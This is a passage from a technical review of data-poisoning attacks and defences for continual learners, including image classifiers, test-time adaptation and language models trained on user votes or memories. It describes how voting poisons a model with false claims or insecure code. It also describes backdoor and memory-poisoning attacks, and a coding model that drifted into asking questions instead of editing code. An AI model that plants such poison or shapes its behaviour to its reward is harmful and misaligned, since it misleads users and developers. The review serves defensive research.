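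Rolling back also has a drawback, because the model learns nothing from the skipped task. Pawlak and colleagues don't report final accuracy with rollback, but we can roughly estimate it from their other results if we assume that skipping the task leaves accuracy on the other tasks the same as in the clean run.

| LwF, average over all tasks | Clean run | Attacked, no defence | Attacked task skipped (estimate) |
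| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 60.5 | 57.8 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10, bait | 60.5 | 46.0 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 48.8 | 39.1 | 38.5 |
| CIFAR-100, bait | 48.8 | 39.9 | 38.5 |

By this measure, rollback helps in only one of the four cases. The estimate slightly understates its value, because a model that skips a task has fewer classes to confuse and goes through less training that could cause forgetting. Rollback mainly benefits the earlier tasks, which on CIFAR-100 would regain the 13 points they lost to the uniform attack. It also makes more sense when the trainer can ask another supplier for a clean version of the data.

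Rolling back could remove the wrong task under Kang and colleagues' attack, because the damage appears only when the learner trains on the task after the poisoned one. If an alarm triggered a rollback at that point, the trainer would discard a clean task and keep the poisoned generator, which would then damage the following task. The trainer would have to save and restore the generator too, and go back more than one task.

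*Adversarial Robust Memory Based Continual Learner* (2025) and *SHIELD* (2026) protect continual learners against inputs that an attacker alters at test time, but this protection doesn't stop poisoned training data from changing the model. Hu and Duan address poisoning and propose detecting it by comparing tasks with one another.

### Keeping a small test for every old task

A trainer who is allowed to keep a few dozen labelled images from each old task could use them only for testing and run the model on them after every update. The table converts some published attack results into the number of extra errors the trainer would see, which gives an idea of what this test would catch. Chance variation (one standard deviation) is in brackets.

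| Attack | Learner and benchmark | Points lost on the target task | Extra errors in 50 images | Extra errors in 500 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label flipping, 1% | DGR, rotated MNIST | 44 | 22 (2) | 218 (6) |
| PACOL, white-box, 5% | DGR, split MNIST | 21 | 11 (2) | 107 (8) |
| PACOL, white-box, 5% | EWC, rotated MNIST | 7 | 4 (3) | 37 (11) |
| PACOL, white-box, 5% | DGR, split CIFAR-10 | 3 | 1 (3) | 13 (9) |
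| False memory | EWC, permuted MNIST | 0 | 0 (1) | 0 (3) |

A trainer who checks 50 images from each old task can easily detect the worst attacks, but would probably miss PACOL against EWC. Checking 500 would reveal it. An attack on all the old tasks at once is easier to detect, because the trainer can combine the results across tasks. With ε at 0.1, the reckless BrainWash attacker lowered accuracy on nine old CIFAR-100 tasks by an average of about 7 points more than clean training did. That would cause about 33 extra errors in 450 images (50 per task), more than three times the chance variation.

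Using the same images every time makes the test more sensitive, because the trainer can see which answers changed. If five images go from right to wrong and none goes the other way, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 32, if changes in both directions are equally likely. Following individual examples is also useful for another reason. *Regression aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* describes how an update can make a detector miss malware that it used to catch, because training minimises an overall loss without requiring particular answers to stay correct.

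The test can't distinguish poisoning from ordinary forgetting. In Pawlak and colleagues' run with LwF on CIFAR-100 without an attacker, accuracy on the first three tasks fell from about 51% to 31% during the last two tasks. A trainer would do better to decide in advance how much accuracy loss is acceptable and reject any update that exceeds it, whatever the cause. Testing every old task after each new one in a 20-task sequence takes 190 comparisons, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate would raise about ten false alarms.

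Backdoors pass the test, as the last row of the table shows, and they can require very little poisoned data. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, altering 0.1% of the samples was enough to plant a backdoor that worked across tasks.

The test images have to be trustworthy, so the trainer should check them by hand. Checking 50 images takes a few minutes and may expose the attack. If a quarter of all the labels are wrong, about 12 of the 50 will be. If 1% are wrong, the trainer has a 40% chance of finding at least one.

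Storage is hardly an obstacle, since fifty CIFAR images take up about 150 kilobytes before compression. A bigger obstacle is that the trainer may not be allowed to keep old data, for instance because it consists of patients' scans. A hospital could then keep its own test scans, run each new version of the model on them and report only the score. This works only as long as the hospital is willing to keep running the tests.

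Failing that, the trainer could use the attacker's method: reconstruct images from the model's own weights before each update, then test the updated model on them. In the BrainWash experiments, such images guided the attack as well as real ones did. The trainer would have to reconstruct them before the model is damaged, and images good enough to serve as a test might reveal some of the private data that the rules were meant to protect.

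## Which attacks can be defended against in theory?

The defences described so far have been tested against particular attacks, and a different attack might get past them. In their ICML 2026 paper, Hu and Duan try to prove which attacks a regularization-based method can withstand. They write in the abstract that "no defense succeeds" if the attacker poisons a fixed proportion of tasks with shifted data or unlimited noise. The theorem behind this claim is narrower, and their positive results need strong assumptions.

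### The rules of the game

After task $t$, the learner's parameters are

$$\theta_t = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \Big[L_t(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta_{t-1})^\top H_t\,(\theta-\theta_{t-1})\Big]$$

where $L_t$ is the loss on the new task's data. The matrix $H_t$ does the job that the coefficient λ and the importance values did in the earlier penalty. The defender's only move is to choose $H_t$ for each task. The attacker knows the current model and data, and adds a perturbation $\delta_t$ to the inputs, the labels or both. The expected sum of the squared changes over the whole task can't exceed a budget $M$. (Most proofs of robustness to poisoning assume an attacker who acts once, before training starts, according to *Keeping up with Dynamic Attackers* (2025). This attacker can react to each new model.)

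The two sides fight over the excess risk, which is the model's total expected loss on clean data from all tasks so far, minus the total for the best single model:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \bar L_s(\theta_t) \;-\; \min_{\theta}\sum_{s=1}^{t} \bar L_s(\theta)$$

Here $\bar L_s$ is the expected loss on task $s$. The defence succeeds if it guarantees convergence, meaning that the error shrinks to zero as the number of tasks $T$ grows.

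Hu and Duan classify attacks in three ways:

- An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks, $K$, grows in proportion to $T$, and infrequent if $K$ stays below some fixed number.
- It is unbounded if the budget $M$ for each poisoned task grows at least in proportion to $T$, and bounded if it grows more slowly or not at all.
- It is shifted if the perturbation has a non-zero average, and non-shifted if it only adds noise. Raising every label by 2 is a shift. Raising or lowering each label by 2 at the toss of a coin uses the same budget but adds only noise.

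| How often | Budget | Type | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Convergence with task-to-task verification |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Faster convergence with the robust feature defence |

These terms describe what happens as the stream gets longer, so they can't classify a single finite attack. Ten poisoned tasks out of 100 are infrequent if the attacker then stops, but frequent if the attacker keeps poisoning one task in ten forever. No attack on the pixels of a fixed number of images is unbounded in this sense, because pixel values can only range from 0 to 1.

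### Why frequent attacks can win

The proof of the impossibility result uses a very simple learner. Each task consists of one number, $y_t$, which is the right answer plus some random noise. The right answer is the same for every task. Training then just averages the old estimate with the new number:

$$\theta_t = c_t\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-c_t)(y_t+\delta_t)$$

A stronger penalty makes $c_t$ larger, so the new task counts for less.

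No choice of penalties lets the learner both resist a constant shift to every task and eliminate its initial error. Suppose the right answer is 3 and the attacker adds 2 to every task. If the learner gradually discounts its starting value, its average estimate approaches 5. If it doesn't, it keeps part of its initial error even when nobody attacks.

This example also shows why the learner can't detect the attack. The poisoned stream looks exactly like an honest stream in which the right answer is 5, so no method of any kind could tell them apart.

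Errors from non-shifted noise tend to cancel out. After many tasks, the estimate is a weighted average, and averaging $T$ tasks reduces the variance of the added noise from $M$ to $M/T$ at best. An attacker whose budget grows in proportion to $T$ removes this benefit. If $M = T$, the added noise contributes a squared error of at least about 1, however long the stream is. If the noise is normally distributed, a plain average is about as good as any estimate, so this limit isn't specific to regularization either.

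But in both cases the attacker poisons every task. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who poisons 10% of tasks, though the definition of "frequent" includes one. If most tasks are clean, a learner might find the poisoned ones by comparing them with the others.

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar et al., 2020) studies a similar problem outside continual learning. A learner receives datasets from several sources at once, and an attacker can replace fewer than half of them. The learner measures the distance between each pair of datasets as the largest difference in average loss between the two for any model it might choose. It then trains only on data from sources whose datasets are close to at least half of the others.

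Konstantinov and colleagues proved that this learner approaches the best possible model as each dataset grows, for any type of model that could learn reliably from enough clean data. If the datasets have a fixed size, adding more sources isn't enough for any learner to do this. The remaining error may be tiny, though. If 10% of sources are corrupt and each has 500 examples, their lower bound on the error rate is 0.0025%. For a learner that simply merges the datasets, the lower bound is about 1.4%, whatever their size.

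So "no guarantee of convergence" can mean an error too small to matter, and a method that compares whole tasks may do much better than the table suggests. A continual learner usually can't make these comparisons because it no longer has the old datasets. The result also assumes that all honest sources draw from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover tasks with different distributions.

### Comparing each task with the one before

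If the attacker poisons only a few tasks, the defender can try to detect and reject them. One test is to flag any task that changes the model a lot, but this can also flag clean tasks that repair the damage. Suppose the averaging learner gives the old estimate and the new number equal weight, and starts at the right answer, 3. A poisoned task with the value 13 moves the estimate to 8. A clean task with the value 3 then moves it back to 5.5, which is also a large change.

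Task-to-task verification combines two consecutive updates so that the earlier state of the model cancels out. With equal weights, the two updates are

$$u_{t-1} = \tfrac{1}{2}(y_{t-1}-\theta_{t-2}), \qquad u_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(y_t-\theta_{t-1})$$

Since $\theta_{t-1} = \theta_{t-2} + u_{t-1}$, we get

$$2u_t - u_{t-1} = y_t - y_{t-1}$$

The score no longer depends on the old estimate $\theta_{t-2}$, so any damage to that estimate doesn't affect it. In the example, the updates are +5 and −2.5, so the score is −10, which is the clean task's value minus the poisoned task's value. If another clean task with value 3 follows, the update is −1.25 and the score is 0, even though the estimate is still wrong.

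The full method uses matrices to do the same thing in the directions that both tasks' data cover, and its score is the length of the result. It needs to store recent models, penalties and curvature, but no old data. For $p$ parameters, that means storing about $3p^2$ numbers, or 18 billion for a linear layer with 768 inputs and 100 outputs. Keeping only the diagonals of the matrices reduces this to a few hundred thousand.

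A high score shows that two neighbouring tasks disagree, but not which of them is poisoned. The published algorithm therefore discards both and restores the model from before them. (Pawlak and colleagues' rollback discards only the newest task.)

### What the convergence theorem needs

Hu and Duan prove convergence for linear regression with squared loss when the attacker can change labels but not inputs. The proof assumes that all tasks have the same true parameters, that a fixed proportion of tasks carry information about each parameter direction, and that the defender knows the variance of the ordinary noise.

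The penalty comes from *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It weights the old parameters by how much information the earlier tasks carried, so every task gets the same weight in the averaging example. Zhao and colleagues proved that, under similar assumptions, this is the best penalty of its type for linear regression without an attacker. For tasks of equal size, the penalty is essentially online EWC.

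With this penalty and a suitable alarm threshold, the theorem bounds the expected squared error in the parameters by a constant times

$$\frac{K^2}{q\,T}$$

where $q$ is the allowed probability of any false alarm over the whole stream. Doubling the number of poisoned tasks quadruples the bound, and doubling the length of the stream halves it. With $K = 10$ and $T = 100$, $K^2/T$ is 1, so the guarantee becomes useful only for much longer streams.

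The threshold is also very lenient. In the averaging example with noise of standard deviation 1, 100 tasks and $q = 5\%$, the alarm sounds only when two neighbouring tasks differ by more than 63. An attacker could add 50 to one task without triggering it, which would move the final average by 0.5, five times its ordinary error. Hu and Duan also give a tighter threshold for noise that rarely takes extreme values.

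There seems to be a more serious gap. Suppose the attacker adds the same huge amount to three tasks in a row:

1. The first poisoned task differs from the clean one before it, so the algorithm discards both.
2. The rollback leaves nothing to compare the second poisoned task with, so the algorithm accepts it.
3. The third matches the second, so the algorithm accepts it too.
4. The next clean task differs from the third. The algorithm discards both and restores the model it had after the second poisoned task.

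The second poisoned task therefore stays in the model, however large the shift. In the averaging example, a shift of size $T$ moves the final estimate by about 1 no matter how long the stream is, even though the attacker poisons only three tasks. The proof's argument that poison must be small to escape detection covers how the score responds to one poisoned task, but not how a poisoned neighbour could cancel that response. The theorem probably needs another condition, such as that no two poisoned tasks are consecutive.

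### Reducing sensitivity to noise

Rejecting suspicious tasks doesn't work if the attacker can poison every task, because the learner would have nothing left to learn from. For frequent, bounded, non-shifted attacks, Hu and Duan accept every task and choose the penalty to limit the noise's effect.

The noise does most harm where the data constrain the model least. If an input is always about 0.1, an error of 1 in the label changes the fitted coefficient by 10. If the input is about 10, the same error changes it by only 0.1. This is why the attacker concentrates the noise where the model is most sensitive to it.

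The robust feature defence strengthens the penalty in the most sensitive directions until they are all equally sensitive. The attacker then gains nothing by choosing one over another, but the model also learns more slowly from clean data in these directions. To calculate the penalty, the defender needs to know the attacker's budget and the variance of the ordinary noise.

The theorem compares this defence with the penalty from Zhao and colleagues. Let $g_j$ be the information that each task carries about direction $j$, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the ordinary noise. The main terms in the two error bounds are

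$$\text{standard: } \max_j \frac{M}{T\,g_j} \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \frac{M+J\sigma^2}{T\big(\sum_{j\le J} f_j\sqrt{g_j}\big)^2}$$

where $J$ is the number of directions with extra protection and $f_j$ is the share of the remaining error that lies in direction $j$. (The standard bound also has a smaller term for ordinary noise.) Besides the linear model and shared parameters, the theorem assumes that all tasks' data vary along the same set of directions, that the protected directions never change, and that the shares $f_j$ settle at constant values.

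The size of the improvement depends heavily on these shares. For example, for two protected directions with $g_1 = 1$ and $g_2 = 100$, and with $M = 100$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the standard term is 0.1. The robust term is about 0.003 if the remaining error is split equally between the two directions. If nearly all of the error lies in the weaker direction, the robust term is about 0.1, which is no improvement over the standard term.

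An attacker can cause the second case by adding normally distributed noise to the weaker direction at every task. As with the plain average, no method can then reliably reduce the squared error in that direction much below $(M+\sigma^2)/(T g_1)$, or about 0.1. The standard penalty already achieves this level. The defence may still help early in the stream, but against this attacker it can't make the error shrink much faster in the long run.

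### What the experiments tested

In their image tests, Hu and Duan shuffled the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and split them into 100 tasks of 500, so each task is a random sample of all the classes. This matches the theory's assumption that the tasks share one answer, but it makes poison easier to detect than in a normal sequence, where a clean task can introduce new classes. It also leaves no distinct earlier task for the model to forget.

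The researchers tested verification by poisoning ten randomly chosen tasks. On CIFAR-100, where the learner trained only a final linear layer on frozen features, the attacker added 10 to all 768 features of every image in those tasks. This attack falls outside the theorem, which covers only changes to labels. Verification flagged any score that exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five. It detected every poisoned task on both datasets, and on CIFAR-100 it kept accuracy close to that of the clean run. The paper shows accuracy only as curves and doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

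A shift this uniform would also show up in the average of each task's features, so the test doesn't show that the more complicated score is necessary. It also doesn't test the gap described above, because ten tasks chosen at random from 100 include three in a row only about 7% of the time. The appendix describes going back only to the model before the current task, while the published algorithm goes back one task further.

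Without a defence, the replay method iCaRL did better than EWC against the shifted attack. Hu and Duan attribute this to the clean examples iCaRL stores. Against frequent noise on CIFAR-100, iCaRL did much worse than the regularization-based methods. They attribute this to iCaRL's lack of a regularization penalty, but an attacker who can poison every task can also poison iCaRL's stored examples, which could explain the result too. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

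The robust feature defence learned faster and lost less accuracy than EWC under frequent noise on CIFAR-100. The attack budget in that test was 2,000 per task, or 4 per image, compared with 76,800 per image for the shifted attack. The defence also reduced error faster than the standard penalty in a simulation with eight parameters and ten tasks, but ten tasks are too few to tell whether the advantage lasts.

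### A guarantee for the total, not for each task

Most of the attacks in this literature that cause real forgetting target particular old knowledge, and the theory barely covers them. Zhao and colleagues point out that when all tasks have the same true parameters, the error in those parameters is the same for every task, so an attacker can't make the model forget one task and keep the rest. They leave tasks with different true parameters to future work, and warn that if the differences are large, continual learning "might not work at all".

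The general definition of excess risk allows tasks to differ, but it compares the learner with the best single model for all of them. Suppose 99 tasks have the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ and one has $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$. The best single value is $\theta = 0.01$, where the excess risk is zero. The loss on the last task is 0.49 there, barely lower than the 0.5 from a model fitted only to the other 99.

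A large network may have parameters that suit every task, in which case zero excess risk would protect them all. But the guarantee holds only in the limit of an infinite stream. In a finite stream, a total excess loss of 2 over 100 tasks could mean 0.02 on each task or 2 on a single task. The attack by Han and colleagues is designed to produce the second outcome, harming one task without affecting the others.

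## What do these attacks mean for systems that learn from their users?

To poison a continual learner, an attacker has to get data into its training. If the system learns from its users, anyone with an account may be able to do that. The damage they can do depends on what the system changes in response to their data.

Some systems collect users' data or ratings and periodically retrain the model on a batch of them. Others update the weights during use (test-time adaptation), usually to handle inputs unlike the training data, such as photos taken in fog. A third design leaves the weights unchanged and stores notes from past interactions, which a language model reads before answering later questions.

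| Design | Catastrophic forgetting? | Inputs | Ratings | Timing | Volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batch retraining | Possible | Users write prompts or upload examples | Users vote, correct or accept | Users can pick the batch if they know the schedule | Depends on accounts and filters |
| Updates during use | Possible | Any input may change the weights | Usually none, because the model labels its own inputs | Takes effect at once | Depends on the attacker's share of traffic |
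| Stored memories | No, because the weights stay fixed | Users can write text that the system stores | Sometimes | Lasts until someone deletes the entry | Many entries may crowd out useful ones |

### A model that trains on every input

*Lethean Attack* (Perry, 2020) showed that inputs alone can make a model forget what it had learned. The attacked model used test-time training, in which a network has one output that classifies an image and another that estimates its rotation. The rotation task needs no human labels because the system itself makes four copies of each image, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. When an image arrives, the system takes one training step on the rotation task and then classifies the image.

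The two tasks share most of the network, so the step also changes the classification loss, by the same formula as before:

$$\Delta L_{\text{class}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{class}} \cdot g_{\text{rot}}$$

Test-time training works when the gradients of the main task and the rotation task point in broadly the same direction. The attacker looks for inputs that reverse the rotation gradient, and Perry found that already rotated images do this. The system assumes that every image arrives upright, so if one arrives on its side, all four of its rotated copies get the wrong label. The attack is a form of label flipping that doesn't require editing any labels.

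Perry tested it on a ResNet-18 that scored 90.2% on CIFAR-10. A few dozen rotated images seriously reduced the model's accuracy, and about 1,000 brought it down to 10%, which is chance for ten classes. The test used ordinary upright images, so the model had lost its old skill. Images of random pixels had no effect. Noisy images and conventional adversarial images (ε = 0.2) caused less forgetting than rotated images did, and more slowly.

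The conditions favoured the attacker, who sent every input during the attack, so no inputs from honest users could counteract it. The attacker also used the model's own training images, though other upright photos would probably work too. A setting that skips images the model is already confident about slowed the attack in preliminary tests but didn't stop it. Perry suggests, but did not test, allowing only updates that agree with earlier gradients, an approach similar to GEM.

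### Later attacks on test-time adaptation

Many newer methods drop the rotation task and train the model on its own predictions. TENT, for example, adjusts the weights to make the model more confident about each batch of inputs. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) reports that earlier studies showed a few poisoned inputs can do substantial harm, and it extends such attacks to devices that personalize a shared model.

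Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that those studies overstated the risk, because some let the attacker read the current weights or see other users' inputs, and others injected all the poison before adaptation began. Their attacker knows only the original weights, the model's answers and the poisoned inputs the attacker sends. The table shows error rates on other users' images, which come from corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The "attacked" columns give the error rates under the most damaging of the seven attacks they tried, which differs from row to row.

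| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, attacked | CIFAR-100-C, no attack | CIFAR-100-C, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 43.8 | 43.8 | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| TENT | 19.7 | 73.9 | 60.3 | 92.1 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 45.2 | 32.2 | 47.3 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 56.1 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 18.3 | 32.1 | 32.8 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 19.1 | 29.1 | 32.3 |

The choice of method matters far more here than it did among the regularization-based methods. An attacker could make TENT much worse than a model that never adapts, but could barely affect CoTTA or ROID. Su and colleagues credit this to averaging. CoTTA answers users from a slow-moving average of its weights, and ROID keeps mixing the original weights back in. (TENT did worse than no adaptation on CIFAR-100-C even without an attacker.)

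The attacker's timing made little difference. For the strongest attack, sending the poison in bursts instead of spreading it out raised the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 36.3% to 36.8%.

ROID's resistance did not extend to a cruder attack. *R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) considers an attacker who knows nothing about the model and doesn't alter any images. The attacker submits images from one class, then resubmits the ones the model gets wrong. The model treats its wrong answers as labels and trains on randomly altered copies of the images, so its confidence in those answers grows. Eventually it may stop predicting that class.

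Under this attack, ROID's error on CIFAR-100-C rose from 29% to 47%, while CoTTA's rose only from 43% to 44%. All seven methods that Hoang and colleagues tested did worse on that benchmark than a frozen model, which never adapts and had an error of 39%. On CIFAR-10-C, the frozen model's error was so high, at 73%, that all seven still beat it under attack. An operator worried about poisoning therefore can't assume that switching adaptation off is safer.

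The attacker needs labelled images to know which answers are wrong, and in these tests they sent 500 batches of 64 images. Slower updates and replaying the original training data both helped, but neither removed the risk. Slower updates delay a persistent attacker but don't stop one. If each step moves the weights that serve users 1% of the way towards freshly trained weights, and the fresh weights stay fixed, 100 steps cover 63% of the distance. Hoang and colleagues add that an ordinary user who keeps resubmitting a misclassified image could cause the same damage by accident.

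These two studies measured errors on the kind of corrupted images that the model was adapting to, so they don't show how much it forgot about clean ones. *SloMo-Fast* and *AcTTA* examine this forgetting, but without an attacker. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) tracked accuracy on the original kind of data through 15 changes in the inputs, and found that TENT, CoTTA and ROID lost more accuracy as the changes went on. So CoTTA and ROID, which withstood the poison in Su and colleagues' tests, still forget during normal use. *AcTTA* (2026) attributes this kind of forgetting to updates that accumulate with no way to reverse them.

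An operator could run the same check on a live system by keeping some original data for testing. The check would have to run often, because Perry's attack did serious damage within a few dozen inputs. Checking 500 stored images after every 50 inputs would mean processing ten test images for each new one.

The check would also miss planted behaviour. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, made a model misclassify only inputs that carried a trigger, with a success rate of about 90%. The operator has no labels to measure accuracy with, but might notice if the model suddenly gave one answer far too often. The attack avoids this sign by keeping the mix of answers close to normal. It works only while the attacker's inputs share a batch with the victim's, so timing does matter here.

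### Votes that change a language model's answers

Language models more often learn from users in batches. A user votes on an answer, and the developer later trains the model to give more answers like the ones users upvoted. Users can't write the answers themselves, so they seem to have little opportunity to poison the training data.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a way around this limit. Their attacker writes a prompt that makes the model choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one when it appears. The choice has to be random because the attacker can't upvote the false statement if the model never produces it, and the model would learn nothing from the vote if it always did.

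The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 2,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned. One false claim was that an invented animal called a wag exists. The model picked this claim in 5% of two-option questions before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts also included the question "What is a Wag?".

A model that guessed between two options would score 50%. The 51% result may therefore reflect forgetting, in which the model lost confidence in the right answer, rather than false memory, in which it learned the wrong one. The 65% result is better evidence that the model learned something false.

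Answers to open questions were much harder to poison. When asked what a wag is, the model went back to its old answer even when 2,000 of 5,000 training examples were poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 were poisoned, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, with a chosen security flaw appearing in 60% of the model's solutions after only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact.

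The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. After training on 100 poisoned examples about fake financial news among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. Hillel and colleagues think the clean feedback failed to cancel the poison because it was about other things. The dot product of the clean and poisoned gradients was close to zero. Honest votes on the same subject would presumably help more, but the researchers did not test that.

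They also say that a second training method, DPO, produced comparable effects. But their figures for DPO are 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones, so on two-option questions the attack was much weaker than with KTO, the method used in the main experiments.

The model did not suffer catastrophic forgetting. Its score on TinyMMLU, a shortened test of general knowledge, hardly changed. The attack instead altered a few chosen answers, as false-memory attacks do, but without needing a trigger. A developer who watched only general scores would miss the attack. Such a short test could also miss smaller side effects, such as the loss of one narrow skill.

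*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies an attacker who can flip votes in a fixed dataset but can't write new prompts. Its analysis is mainly theoretical. The paper notes that votes affect a model less directly than numerical rewards do, which makes the result of an attack harder to predict.

### Language models also forget without an attacker

Most of the evidence that language models forget during later training concerns accidental forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, points out that developers now train models in several stages after the initial one, then revise them again after release. Each round can weaken what the model learned in earlier ones. The survey cites Luo and colleagues, who found that domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as instruction training went on. Among models with 1 to 7 billion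 parameters, the larger ones forgot more.

Some of this loss may be less serious than it looks. The survey also describes research on "spurious forgetting", in which a model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. Such losses are recoverable, and freezing the lowest layers largely prevents them. None of the poisoning experiments on image classifiers described earlier tested whether a little retraining would restore the old accuracy, so some of the damage they measured could also be spurious forgetting.

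Averages can hide forgetting in language models, as they do in image classifiers. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore counts the questions a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it, separately from those that changed the other way. If 80 of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong and another 80 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 160 answers have changed. The method also corrects for lucky guesses. Choosing which abilities to test is harder. According to *CapTrack* (2026), most earlier studies covered only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in real use.

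Safety training is the best-studied case, and even harmless data may weaken it. The order of training also matters. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a two-task experiment in which safety declined more when the other task came after safety training than when it came before. The paper extends the question to all six orders of three tasks.

*Unforgotten Safety* covers both accidental loss of safety and deliberate poisoning, since some of its fine-tuning data contained harmful examples. Continual-learning methods preserved safety in both cases, on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Dark experience replay, which trains on stored examples together with the model's old outputs for them, worked best and preserved safety even at high poison ratios. (It is abbreviated DER but is unrelated to the DER in *Catastrophic Learning*.)

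That result fits the earlier experiments in which a clean replay buffer protected old tasks. A developer who trains on user data could get the same protection by storing the replayed examples where users can't add to them. More replay isn't always better, though. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding too many safety examples made models refuse harmless requests.

### Memories outside the weights

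If a language model stores its memories as text, an attacker can't make its weights forget anything. The attacker can still put false or malicious notes into the memory, and the model may act on them. Later entries can also make the system worse at earlier tasks.

Repair is easier in principle, because deleting the bad notes removes their influence without retraining, but someone or something has to find them first. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, propose a defence that weakly reactivates stored memories and lets unreinforced ones fade. They report that it cut the success rate of backdoor attacks by more than 95% while the system stayed useful for normal tasks.

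How far the damage spreads depends on who shares the memory. If each account has its own, a malicious user mostly harms themselves, unless they can get text into another account's memory. If a whole company shares one memory, a single bad note can affect many more people.

### How one company trains on its users

Cursor, a code editor, updates two of its models from user interactions several times a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions users accept. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say that most other language model providers train on fixed datasets or pay people for labels, and release a new model only every few months.

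*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's model for writing and editing code. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, and each cycle uses billions of tokens (pieces of text) from user interactions. Before each release, the company tests for serious regressions. This is a form of old-task test, limited to the abilities the test set includes.

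Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of Tab's reward that shows how users could influence it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model should therefore show suggestions that users accept at least a quarter of the time. Suppose honest users accept a certain bad suggestion 20% of the time. If attackers who always accept it make up a share $s$ of the users who see it, the acceptance rate becomes $0.2 + 0.8s$, which passes 25% once $s$ exceeds about 6%. Attackers who always reject a good suggestion would need a share of about 17% to suppress it if honest users accept it 30% of the time.

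Those shares would be enormous in absolute terms across 400 million requests, but much smaller for a suggestion about a rarely used programming library. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, so these numbers only illustrate the principle. Neither post discusses malicious users.

The Composer post describes the model losing a useful behaviour by accident. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and the model received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and it edited less and less. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. An attacker who found such a flaw first might be able to push the model in the same direction, but nobody has tested this, and none of the attack experiments in this area targeted a live product.

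### A hypothetical weekly update

In an invented example, an app identifies birds from photos. Every week the company trains the current model on that week's 20,000 photos, using the names that users confirmed or corrected, and then deletes the photos. It also holds back a tenth of the photos for testing.

Suppose that in the second week of January, an attacker uses many accounts to upload 200 photos of swallows, 1% of the week's data, and "corrects" each name to "swift". In the *PACOL* experiments, label flipping at a similar rate severely damaged a learner that used generative replay.

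The attacker chose January because swallows are away for the winter. In July, honest users would upload perhaps 1,000 swallow photos a week, so only 17% of the labels would be wrong. By the earlier calculation, the model would still give the right name a probability of about 83%. In January, honest users might upload only ten, so 95% of the labels would be wrong.

The company's test contains about 20 of the poisoned photos and one correctly labeled photo of a swallow. A damaged model that now calls every swallow a swift matches the 20 false labels and is marked wrong once. A healthy model would name all 21 birds correctly but be marked wrong 20 times, so the damaged model scores about one percentage point higher.

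Suppose the company had also saved 50 hand-checked photos of each of 200 species. If accuracy on swallows falls from 90% to 40%, errors on the 50 swallow photos rise from 5 to 30, an increase more than ten times the variation expected by chance. But average accuracy over the 10,000 saved photos falls by only a quarter of a percentage point, so the company has to check accuracy for each species separately.

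Without the saved photos, the company would probably learn of the problem in April, when the swallows return and users complain. The model would have gone through about 12 more updates by then. Restoring the January weights would undo the damage but also discard three months of learning.

The company could also have limited the attack by keeping all its photos and retraining from scratch. Last summer's 10,000 correct swallow photos would then outnumber the false ones by 50 to 1, and the attacker would gain nothing by waiting for winter. A simple count of labels before training wouldn't have helped much, because the false photos were labeled "swift", although 200 swifts should look odd in January, when swifts are also away.

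An attacker could get past the label count by slightly altering photos of ducks, which are common in January, and leaving their labels correct, as *PACOL* does. Testing on the saved photos would still reveal a large drop in accuracy on swallows, but not a backdoor.
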